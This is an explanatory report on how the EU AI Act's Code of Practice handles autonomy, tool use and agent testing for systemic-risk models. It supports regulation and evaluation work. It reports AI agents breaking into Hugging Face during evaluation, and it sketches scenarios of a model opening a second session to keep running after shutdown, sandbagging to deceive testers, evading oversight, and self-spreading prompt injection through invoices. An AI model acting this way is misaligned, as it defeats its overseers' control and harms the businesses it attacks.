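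### Designation below the compute threshold

A model normally enters the upper tier because its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model can also enter under Article 51(1)(b) if the Commission decides, taking into account the criteria in Annex XIII, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model with "high impact capabilities".

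Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. This takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, so the presumption of systemic risk doesn't apply. But the developer has trained the model mainly on long tasks in a web browser and a command line, and it handles them as well as models several times its size. The Commission could still designate it as a model with systemic risk, and the developer would then have to meet all the duties in Article 55.

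The first four criteria, reproduced on Prighter's *Annex XIII* page, are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the training compute, and the types of input and output. Point (e) covers what the model can do, including its level of autonomy and the tools it has access to. The remaining criteria concern reach, such as the number of business users. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page calls for an "overall assessment" of all these, while the Commission says in its help-desk answer on agents that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive". The two statements are compatible if autonomy can settle a case that is close on the other evidence.

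The standard of comparison also rises as models improve, because Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. A model that could work alone for an hour was remarkable in 2024 but is ordinary in December 2026. A small model therefore has to keep up with the most advanced models for its autonomy to count much as a risk factor.

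Point (e) doesn't explain whose tools count. Any model that can write a tool call can in principle use whatever a builder connects to it. If only the provider's own tools counted, a provider could weaken the case for designation by selling a model without tools and leaving customers to add them. But a single customer's reckless choice of tools could affect the model's classification if every customer's tools counted. The Commission should consider the tools that the provider supplies and those that builders commonly connect. The Annex already counts users, whom the provider doesn't fully control either.

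### Who starts the procedure, and has the Commission used it?

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, a body of independent experts that advises on enforcement. The provider must wait at least six months after the decision to ask for a reassessment, and must give objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission upholds the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again. The Commission must also keep a public, up-to-date list of these models, while protecting trade secrets.

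The European Commission announced the new panel's 60 members on 1 June (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). They serve in a personal capacity for renewable 24-month terms, and most work in academia, according to the Commission. The panel's alerts don't bind the Commission, which makes the decision itself.

So far, the panel's visible work has concerned models whose providers are already in the upper tier. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel contributed questions to the requests for information that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents. The report on the 23 November 2026 meeting mentions no qualified alert or designation.

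The Commission has probably not designated any model under Article 51(1)(b), but this is unconfirmed. One legal digest reported three designations in May 2026. The Commission's announcements don't confirm this. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions AI agents and AI acting outside human control, but no designated model. If the digest is right, the Commission must have acted on its own initiative, because the scientific panel did not yet exist.

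That would be unsurprising, since the concern so far has been that the compute threshold covers too many models. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. The experts who led the drafting of the Safety and Security Chapter had assumed only 5 to 15 providers would fall under it, and in July 2025 they urged the Commission to consider thresholds based on capability as well as compute. If the Commission raised the compute threshold, more capable models would fall below it and point (e) would matter more.

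### Three lists of risk sources

Once a model is in the upper tier, a signatory has to work through Appendix 1.3 of the Chapter. The European Commission's text lists 37 potential sources of systemic risk under three headings, and the lists are not exhaustive. The first heading covers capabilities, meaning what the model can do, and the second covers propensities, meaning what it tends to do. The third covers affordances, meaning what the model's setting lets it do, and other circumstances such as the number of users.

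Autonomy and tools appear under more than one heading:

| Subject | Capabilities | Tendencies | Affordances and context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting alone | Operating autonomously; long-horizon planning; evading human oversight | Misalignment with human intent; harmful resistance to having its goals changed | Level of human oversight |
| Tools | Using tools, including "computer use"; controlling physical systems | Deploying capabilities in harmful ways | Access to tools, computing power or physical systems |
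| Other AI systems | No specific entry | Colluding with them; mis-coordination or conflict | Interactions with them |

It makes sense to list the ability to use tools separately from access to them, because a model can have either without the other. A model may be excellent at operating a computer but run in a chat window with no computer attached, while another may be poor at it and still have a live connection to a bank. The provider largely determines the first two columns by training the model. The builder often determines the third. The invoice firm, for example, chooses whether its agent can pay without approval. The provider has to foresee such choices as far as it reasonably can.

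The Code's entries on other AI systems are brief, and the four risks that every signatory must assess don't include a separate one for groups of agents. Critics fault the Code for this. "Colluding" might describe purchasing agents at rival firms that settle on the same high price without being told to. Mis-coordination might be as simple as a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent sending each other the same query all night.

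In summer 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), an assessment by the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, quotes the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio. He says that loss of control could arise from a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and that all three were present in this case. These conditions correspond closely to the Code's division into tendencies, capabilities and affordances. The incident supports the Code's choice to examine all three, because a test of capability alone would have missed the goal and the environment.

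### From a source to a systemic risk

Under Measure 2.1, a signatory must identify its model's systemic risks in two ways. It must always include four specified risks, set out in Appendix 1.4:

- **CBRN:** enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents.
- **Loss of control:** humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
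- **Harmful manipulation:** enabling the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

The signatory must also list other possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and analyse their nature and sources to decide which are systemic. Appendix 1.2 gives three essential characteristics of systemic risk, taken from the Act's definition. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale across the value chain. Speed, irreversibility and the ability to set off chain reactions are only contributing characteristics.

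Measure 2.2 then requires the signatory to develop scenarios for each risk it has identified, and Measure 3.3 requires it to model the pathways through which each risk could occur. Autonomy and tool access matter most in these steps, because "loss of control" is too general to analyse without specifying what the model can access, how long it runs and who monitors it.

### A model that gains computer use

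Under Measure 7.6, giving a model access to additional tools can require an updated Model Report if the provider has reasonable grounds to believe that this access materially undermines the case for calling the model's risks acceptable. For example, the provider of a frontier model that can already call functions in text might want to sell a version that reads a screen and controls a mouse and keyboard. Computer use could undermine the case because it opens up almost any program a person can operate, whereas adding a calculator wouldn't. If it does, the provider must complete the full assessment before releasing the new version, since it is making the change deliberately.

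The provider first considers the sources of risk. The model's capability to use tools is now stronger, and its access to tools, which counts as an affordance, is wider. Human oversight may also have weakened, because it is harder for a person to follow several hundred clicks than to read a proposed function call.

At the identification stage, the provider must list the four specified risks regardless of its own view of them. Suppose a staff member also suggests mass benefit fraud, with the model filling in thousands of online claims. The provider has to consider whether this risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. It probably isn't if simple scripts can already submit such claims, but it may be if the benefit offices' defences stop everything except the newest models. In that case, the provider would then consider the risk's likely impact and spread.

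The scenarios might include these:

| Specified risk | What computer use could add |
|---|---|
| CBRN | The model orders materials and operates laboratory software for someone who lacks the training |
| Loss of control | During a long task, the model opens a second session on a cloud service so that it can continue after its operator stops the first |
| Cyber offence | The model breaks into a bank's network and operates a payment program that has no API |
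| Harmful manipulation | The model runs thousands of social media accounts through ordinary browsers |

To model the cyber scenario, the provider could divide the attack into three steps and estimate the chance of success at each. The figures here are invented. Suppose the model gets into the network in 50% of attempts and then obtains an administrator's rights in 40% of those. Without computer use, it manages to operate the payment program only 2% of the time. With computer use, it succeeds 30% of the time:

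Before: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.4%

After: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 6%

Changing only that step makes the whole attack fifteen times as likely to succeed. An attacker can also run many copies, which is why the Appendix lists scalability as a source of risk alongside tools. If a hundred attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would rise from about 33% to 99.8%. The true figures would be lower, because real attempts against similar targets would tend to fail for the same reasons.

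The Chapter doesn't require such arithmetic. Under Measure 3.4, the provider must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but can express the result as a score such as "moderate". The provider then compares its findings with acceptance criteria it has set itself, adding a safety margin for things like tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider could release the model without computer use.

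Such an analysis depends on the quality of its scenarios. If the provider overlooks the case where a model needs computer use to operate a payment program without an API, computer use will seem to change the risk very little.

### Why a wrong payment usually falls outside

Appendix 1.3 lists sources of the invoice agent's errors, including "lack of performance reliability", a tendency to hallucinate and inappropriate use of the model. But identifying a source is only the first step of the analysis, and a wrong payment of €20,000 fails the later tests. It has no significant impact on the EU market and doesn't spread. Misreading an account number also isn't specific to high-impact capabilities, since weaker models do it more often.

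Some of this changes when many firms use the same model. Suppose 40,000 firms run invoice agents on it, each paying 500 invoices a month at an average of €2,000, and the provider releases a new version that gets the account number wrong in 0.5% of payments. One firm would make two or three wrong payments a month, worth about €5,000. Together, the firms would make 100,000 a month, worth €200 million. The harm would spread through the value chain and could plausibly have a significant market impact, although banks would recover some of the money.

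The error might still not count as a systemic risk, because a weaker model would also make it. A provider could cite the statement published with the Chapter, in which the drafting experts say that the duties should apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. One could reply that firms let agents make payments unsupervised only because the newest models have become good enough to trust, so the reliance is specific to the frontier even if the error isn't. That argument has some force, but it stretches the wording. If it succeeded, almost any widespread fault in a popular frontier model could qualify as a systemic risk.

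A deliberate attack is easier to bring within the Chapter. For example, an invoice could contain hidden text that makes each agent that reads it send the same invoice to the firm's other contacts. If every infected agent infected three more, the tenth round alone would reach 3^10, or 59,049, agents. The attack would be fast and cascading, so a provider should consider it under cyber offence even if each theft were small.

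Other failures are not systemic risks, even when they are serious for the people involved. A recruitment agent that unfairly rejects 200 applicants may breach discrimination law, but the model provider must manage the problem as a systemic risk only if it has all three characteristics of one, for example because a frontier model spreads the same bias through hiring across the EU.

### Where providers draw the line on autonomy

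The Code doesn't specify how much autonomy is too much. Measure 4.1 requires signatories to define measurable, capability-based risk tiers for the four specified risks, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. They may also use tendencies, risk estimates and other suitable metrics to define the tiers. Nothing requires a tier for autonomy itself, and neither of the two provider frameworks described here set a binding one in its 2025 version.

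OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 treated "long-range autonomy" as a research category, without a threshold that triggered safeguards. Autonomy was instead part of the thresholds for particular dangers. In cybersecurity, a model reached the "High" level if, for example, it could automate entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reached "Critical" if, given tools, it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention. For AI self-improvement, "High" meant being as useful to each OpenAI researcher as a very capable mid-career research engineer. One test for "Critical" was producing a generational improvement in models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months.

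Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 took a similar approach. One of its thresholds for AI research was a model that could fully automate the work of any team at Google focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. It also had an exploratory level for a model that understood its situation and could evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, Google couldn't rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control. This level is closer to a threshold for autonomy, but it concerns escape from supervision rather than how long a model can work unattended. An agent would not reach it just by keeping a company's books for a month without help.

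Signatories must reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months, so later versions may set different thresholds.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (November 2025) gives a more exact measure. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, wrote it for a hypothetical developer, drawing mainly on the Chapter. Its sample tier for cyber offence covers a model that can carry out damaging attacks autonomously at no more than the cost of human experts. A model reaches the tier if it can solve, with 50% reliability, attack challenges that would take a median expert eight hours. A 50% success rate matters because an attacker needs to succeed only once, and four independent attempts would give a 94% chance of at least one success. The draft also calls for lighter tests before a developer gives its model new tools, so a model would be tested before it gained computer use.

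METR presents its tier as an illustration and says the Code doesn't prescribe it. A provider could choose four hours or forty. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, says the requirement to define tiers in advance offers some protection, because it stops a provider from adjusting its risk tolerance to suit a particular release. This protection is limited because a provider can revise its framework between releases. The provider must record how and why in a changelog and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it, so the AI Office would at least see a convenient change.

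A regulator could check whether each company had kept to its own autonomy threshold, but would struggle to tell which company tolerated the most risk, because the thresholds use different measures. METR's sample threshold counts hours of expert work, OpenAI's refers to "reasonably hardened" targets, and Google's uses the output of its own research teams. These differences support the argument in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Lena, 2026) that the AI Office is enforcing against definitions that rest partly on providers' own criteria. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would show providers' choices without dictating them.

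## How must a model be tested for use in agents?

If a model has systemic risk, a signatory must test it with scaffolding and tools like those that agent builders will probably connect to it, and with at least as much skill as a likely attacker would have. The signatory doesn't have to test each builder's agent. If the invoice firm uses such a model, the provider should know what the model can do with access to a command line and a payment system, but the firm's own control loop will be untested unless the firm has tested it.

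These rules are in Appendix 3 of the Safety and Security Chapter, and they apply to the full assessment that a signatory completes before release. Lighter checks during development don't have to follow them. The Chapter doesn't cover models below the upper tier, so the provider of such a model may never have tested it as an agent.

### Bringing out what the model can do

A model can fail a test because it lacks the ability, or because the testers gave it a poor prompt, no tools or too little time. Appendix 3.2 therefore requires "model elicitation", which the European Commission's text defines as technical work that systematically enhances a model's capabilities so that testers can measure the full range it is likely to attain. The text mentions scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning, prompt engineering, rate limits and test-time compute (the computing power a model uses while working on a task).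 Signatories must use techniques that are at least state of the art, which the glossary places beyond best practice. They must also minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers, for instance by deliberately underperforming.

The Appendix then sets two minimums. The first is that the provider must match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario being examined. A criminal group attacking banks could write a loop that retries failed attacks, add scanning tools and pay for long runs, so the provider must test with a loop, tools and budget at least as good. If the weights are public, the group could also fine-tune away the model's refusals, so the provider must do the same when testing.

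The second minimum requirement is to match the model's expected use context, for example with "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access". The provider should base its expectations on two kinds of integration. The first is any integration "planned or considered for the model", which must include the provider's own products. The wording isn't limited to those, so a large customer's plans should also count if the provider has heard about them.

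The other is any integration that people already use with similar models, if the provider knows of it and can't exclude a similar use of its own model. Under the glossary's definition, similar models can include those of other companies. If builders commonly connect a rival's model to bank accounts, a provider with a comparable model must account for this, even if none of its own customers has done so.

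Signatories must monitor their models after release, and the Chapter's examples of how to do this include watching software repositories and public forums. A provider that does so will know about the popular scaffolds, even though the condition about knowledge seems to give providers a reason not to look. The condition about exclusion is harder to interpret. A ban in the acceptable use policy probably doesn't exclude a use, because customers can ignore it. Selling the model without tool calling, or only to vetted customers, would be a more convincing way to exclude it. A provider that publishes its model's weights can exclude very few uses.

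"Equivalent" can't mean identical. To test a model for use in invoice agents, a provider could build a mock inbox, order database and bank, and let the model work through a long queue of invoices without approval. The provider wouldn't need the firm's prompts. It would also look for different failures from those that worry the firm. For example, it might check whether hidden text in one invoice could make the agent pass the attack on to hundreds of other companies.

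### How much scaffolds and budgets change the results

The idea that software around a model changes what it can do is older than the Code. In 2023, Yao and colleagues introduced ReAct, a simple loop in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting, which is still the usual baseline.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared ReAct with two more structured scaffolds. One divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the other writes a complete plan before carrying it out. Starace ran five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of general office-assistant tasks such as browsing the web and reading files. Each model was to attempt each question three times under each scaffold, and 5,907 runs finished.

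On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with the ReAct scaffold and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. These figures exclude runs that an API error spoiled. If those runs count as failures, the gap between Opus's best and worst scaffolds falls from 28 points to 14. The gap was 17 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 6 for GPT-5.5.

The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two had web search and a text editor, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the loop. That matters less for the Code, which calls for providers to match both scaffolding and tools. Starace also ran the models without their reasoning modes, partly to control costs, and the gaps might differ with reasoning on.

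No scaffold was best for every model. A scaffold that plans first gave Gemini 86% on the harder questions, the highest score in the study. With the same scaffold, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 22.6% on the easier questions, 23 points below its best. A provider therefore can't rely on one scaffold for every model it releases.

Scores on coding tests also vary with the scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. The gap may be shrinking as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected figures in which the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored from 73.2% to 77.6%. A scaffold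 of about 100 lines of code came within a percentage point of the best result.

Starace had expected stronger models to depend less on their scaffolds. Among Anthropic's models, this was true for the easier questions once the spoiled runs were removed, but not for the harder ones. The two sets of results are compatible if scaffolds matter most for tasks near the limit of what a model can do, which are also the tasks that matter most in a test for systemic risk.

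Sometimes a scaffold mainly changes how much a model costs to run. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran the same models under three scaffolds. One model scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower with one of them, but the main effect was on how much text the models had to process. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one scaffold and 2.6 million with another. A provider shouldn't dismiss such a result, because an attacker who pays half as much per success can get twice as many successes for the same money.

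The token budget for each attempt can matter as much as the scaffold. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with token budgets far above the usual ones. Most of its authors work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. In the main experiment, six models from Anthropic and OpenAI used one simple scaffold and made ten attempts at each task. In half of the attempts, they received feedback on whether each answer was correct.

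| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |

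The FrontierMath result is uncertain because it covers only 12 problems and the gain varied greatly between models. The cyber results matter more for the Code. On 71 hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so the researchers hadn't measured any model's best possible performance. The models found out whether each attempt had worked, which is realistic because an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has succeeded.

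A larger token budget doesn't always improve a model's results. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a testing exercise in which one model reached its token limit in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, another set of hacking tasks, but a much larger budget brought almost no improvement. A provider has to test its model with a larger budget to find out whether the results improve.

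### Rigour, staff and time

Appendix 3.1 requires tests to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Results must be accurate in the test setting, be a usable guide to behaviour outside it, and be consistent when someone repeats the test. The glossary's examples include using adequate sample sizes, varying the prompts and reading what the model did.

Reading the records is especially important for agents, because a fault in the surrounding software can look like a weakness in the model. The API error in Starace's study halved the apparent effect of the scaffold on Opus. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, 13 runs failed because two scaffolds gave the model one version of a program and the grading software used another. Appendix 3.4 requires signatories to give test teams enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is.

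Safeguards can distort results in the same way. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's filters blocked some prompts that outside testers sent to Claude Fable 5. In Anthropic's apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered those prompts instead, so part of the score measured the wrong model. The Code requires that test teams have adequate access to the model, including, as appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards. They should then test the safeguards separately, under attack, to the extent that the provider relies on them to call the risk acceptable.

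Teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, so a team testing for biological risk needs people who understand laboratories as well as language models. Indicative qualifications include a doctorate or three years' relevant work. Teams must also have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. The Chapter gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods, but does not set a fixed minimum.

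Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, who must not depend on the provider financially or be under its control. Signatories are exempt if the model is similarly safe or safer than a reference model, or if they searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still failed to appoint anyone suitable. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

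SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows what outside testers can do in less than 20 days. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, received access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, a span of 15 working days counting both dates. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. SecureBio tested several versions, including one without biological safeguards. It found that an early version with the outer filters switched off rarely refused requests to help evade screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of these requests.

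SecureBio received the updated versions on 6 November, which left it a week to test them. That is short, but SecureBio had tested earlier OpenAI models and could compare the results, and under the Chapter the time can depend on how new the method is. A team building a realistic mock bank from scratch would have a stronger case for the full 20 days.

### The exemption for similarly safe models

A provider that releases a slightly weaker or cheaper version of an existing model may not need outside evaluators. Appendix 2 lets it treat the new model as "similarly safe or safer" with regard to a particular risk if three conditions hold:

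- The provider foresees no materially different risk scenario.
- The new model scores no higher on light benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
- The provider knows of no other difference that could materially increase the risk.

The older model must itself qualify as a safe reference model by meeting three conditions. It must either have been through the full assessment or have been released before the Chapter's publication in July 2025. The provider must also know enough about it, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The Chapter's drafters named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models then on the market, so those models could serve as references if they meet the other two conditions.

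For agents, the light benchmarks are the weak point. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly models rank under different scaffolds, with a higher number meaning more similar rankings. It found 0.85 on one benchmark but only 0.15 on another, which tests web browsing. A new model could therefore look weaker than the reference model under one scaffold and stronger under another. A provider that relies on the exemption should compare both models under several scaffolds, even if the benchmarks are light.

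Tools can also rule out the exemption. If the new model can operate a computer and the reference model couldn't, they differ in a capability, and the provider will often foresee new scenarios as well. Matching scores on written questions wouldn't be enough to show that the exemption applies.

Anthropic used a similar comparison for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, though not explicitly under Appendix 2. It judged that the model posed no more chemical and biological risk than the stronger Mythos 5 and had weaker cyber capabilities. It still published results from outside testing by UK AISI, which ran the model in a simulated network.

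### What system cards reveal

A system card is a developer's published account of its safety tests of a model. The Model Report is a separate document that the provider sends to the AI Office. It must explain how the provider elicited the model's abilities, compare scores across test settings, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The public is entitled only to a summary of the report, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A test missing from the system card may therefore still be in the report.

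A model's risk tier can depend closely on the tools it has. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) places the model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity because of the attacks it can develop on its own "with the right tools and access". Testing the model in a chat window without tools could have missed this ability.

OpenAI also tested how the model behaves as an agent. Some tests connected it to outside services in a chat and judged the actions it took as well as its final answer. Another simulated more than 54,000 internal tasks in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation closely matches one expected use, but a good result with OpenAI's own scaffold and tasks may not hold with a customer's.

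The card also reports that the model resisted 99.79% of OpenAI's automated attempts to redirect it through instructions hidden in outside content, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If hostile invoices sent to the invoice firm succeeded at the same rate, about two in every thousand would redirect the model, compared with about 38 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The firm shouldn't rely on that exact number, because OpenAI also uses automated attacks of this kind in training, and a human fraudster may try something different. Gray Swan, an outside security company, also ran attacks on the model, and the card lists UK AISI and Apollo Research as outside evaluators of the model's alignment.

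The capability categories in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. They do not include harmful manipulation, which every signatory must assess, so OpenAI has to cover it elsewhere. In 2025, OpenAI also did not repeat its safety tests for the version of GPT-5 that runs several lines of reasoning in parallel, because it considered the ordinary version's results a strong enough guide. The later evidence on token budgets makes skipping such tests harder to defend without running at least a sample of them at the higher setting.

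Anthropic's card for Opus 5 lists five cyber tests, including finding and exploiting flaws in real software. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that METR tested the model's ability to do AI research and that its findings were consistent with Anthropic's. Both companies use outside testers, but the companies choose which risks the testers assess. The Code requires independent evaluation for each systemic risk unless an exception applies, so a biology specialist's report can't replace an outside cyber test.

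Public evidence about Google is older. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' reporting on their elicitation, both with each other and with Appendix 3.2. For Google, it used Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google has since released newer models, so the comparison is a poor guide to how it now tests models for use in agents.

### Scaffolds that builders invent later

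However thoroughly a provider tests a model, some builder will eventually connect it to something that wasn't tested. The Code doesn't require providers to test with scaffolds that don't exist yet, but Measure 4.1 does require a safety margin. When a provider compares its test results with its acceptance criteria, it must leave room for later improvements in the model's capabilities, for tests that failed to show everything the model can do, and for safeguards that people might get around. It must also consider how accurate similar assessments have been.

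The Code doesn't specify the size of the margin, but a provider can use its own tests to estimate one. McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast a score is still rising at the largest budget they tried:

g = [y(C) − y(C/2)] / log₁₀ 2

Here C is the largest budget, y is the score in percent, and g is the gain in percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens. Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks with 25 million tokens and 63% with 50 million. Then g is 3 / 0.301, or about 10 points. If the trend continued, the model would reach about 73% with 500 million tokens. If the provider's next risk tier began at 70%, a measured score of 63% wouldn't be enough to show that the model was below it. The researchers use g to describe their results rather than to forecast, and real curves flatten eventually, but the estimate is better than assuming that the score stops rising at the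 largest budget tested.

The margin for scaffolding is harder to estimate, because a new scaffold can raise scores suddenly. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends testing a model under several scaffolds and not crediting the model with an advantage that comes from one of them. That is sensible for ranking models, but for a dangerous capability the provider should start from the highest score it obtained, since an attacker will also choose the scaffold that works best. It should then add a margin for scaffolds it hasn't tried. Adding the 28 points that Starace found for Opus to every score would put many models in the next tier whatever their real risk. A provider that has tried five good scaffolds and found that their scores differ by no more than two points can justify a much smaller margin than one that has tried only one scaffold.

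The record of past assessments should also affect the margin. In its card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents in cyber evaluations had made it less certain. A provider could similarly adjust its margin for scaffolding by checking how much better the previous model performed in customers' agents than in the provider's own tests.

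The Model Report must also state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the provider's justification for release would no longer hold. For example, a provider might state that its justification would fail if a public scaffold raised the model's score on a named set of hacking tasks above 70%. The provider could then watch for that result, and the AI Office could ask whether it had occurred. The provider must update the report if a stated condition occurs, or if the model's use in agents otherwise changes enough to undermine the justification.

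This works best for a model that the provider runs on its own servers, because the provider can add filters or restrict access when a new scaffold turns out to be dangerous. The provider of an open-weight model needs a wider safety margin before release, because it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, and updating its report won't change what those copies can do.

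## What must a provider do once others have built agents on its model?

A signatory must monitor a model with systemic risk until it takes the model off the market. It must also update its Model Report if its case for the model's safety weakens, and restrict or withdraw the model if the risk becomes unacceptable. It doesn't have to supervise the agents that others build. If the invoice firm's agent pays the wrong supplier, these duties don't require the provider to act, but they might if thousands of agents began to follow the same hidden instruction.

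All of these duties come from the Safety and Security Chapter. The provider of a smaller model has few duties to builders after release beyond keeping its documentation up to date.

### What monitoring has to cover

Under Measure 3.5, a signatory must gather information about its model's capabilities, tendencies, affordances and effects so that it can judge whether a systemic risk has become unacceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. It therefore doesn't need to track how often invoice agents misread a date, but it should want to know if customers have started letting agents move large sums without approval.

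The European Commission's text of the Chapter lists eleven example monitoring methods, including user feedback, bug bounties and privacy-preserving analysis of inputs and outputs. Signatories must take the list into account but don't have to use every method. On 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed one of the methods, analysing a model's usage, with the Signatory Taskforce, a forum it chairs. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the office explained how this analysis can form part of monitoring, because it complements the tests done before release.

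Providers have less choice about their own products, since they must monitor the model inside any system they supply or run themselves. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows what a company can learn this way. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns in Claude Code, its coding agent, rose from about 25 minutes to more than 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, so better models alone don't explain it. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, so they hadn't simply stopped supervising.

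The Code lists the level of human oversight as a source of systemic risk, and a provider can't fully measure before release how that level will change as users gain experience.

Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model after release, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. This access includes the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the model's written reasoning. A provider generally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. An evaluator could use this access to build a mock invoice agent and attack it with a new scaffold. The access doesn't extend to the firm's real agent, which the provider can't give anyone access to.

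### What a provider can see of a customer's agent

The invoice firm's model provider receives every request from the firm's program, including the list of tools. It learns whether a payment went through only if the program reports the outcome in a later request. Even then, the provider can't tell from the reported text whether the payment was real, because a mock bank could have produced the same text.

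Anthropic ran into these limits when it sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API. It could not reliably link requests into sessions, so it analysed each call in isolation. It couldn't tell whether the financial trades its model ordered took place, and it believed that many apparent data thefts were tests. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. These estimates are uncertain because Claude classified the calls and customers may have checks that don't show up in API traffic.

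Groups of agents are even harder to follow. If the invoice firm runs its reading agent on one company's model and its paying agent on another's, neither provider sees the whole process. An attacker can likewise split a task between different companies' models so that each request looks harmless.

Some customers have agreements that bar the provider from storing their traffic. The provider can still filter each request as it arrives and count how often the filter triggers, but it can't search past traffic when someone discovers a new kind of attack. Anthropic has the right to retain data for models it designates as "Covered Models", which partly solves this problem for those models.

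When a model's weights can be downloaded, the provider learns almost nothing about how people use it unless users report it or post about it. The *International AI Safety Report 2025*, in its update on technical safeguards, describes watermarks that developers can embed in the weights and methods for inferring whether one model was fine-tuned from another. These can help an investigator who already has a suspicious model trace its origin, but they don't let the developer detect that someone has connected a copy to a bank. The monitoring duty also ends when the provider retires the model from the market, although downloaded copies keep working.

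The Code makes some allowance for what a provider doesn't know about how others use its model. Under Measure 10.1, a signatory must record how its model fits into AI systems, but only as far as it knows. It must keep the record for at least ten years after release and give it to the AI Office on request. For the invoice agent, the provider might record that customers of this type connect the model to order databases and payment tools, and that it doesn't know how many require approval. In its Model Report, the provider must also explain its uncertainties and assumptions about how others will integrate the model.

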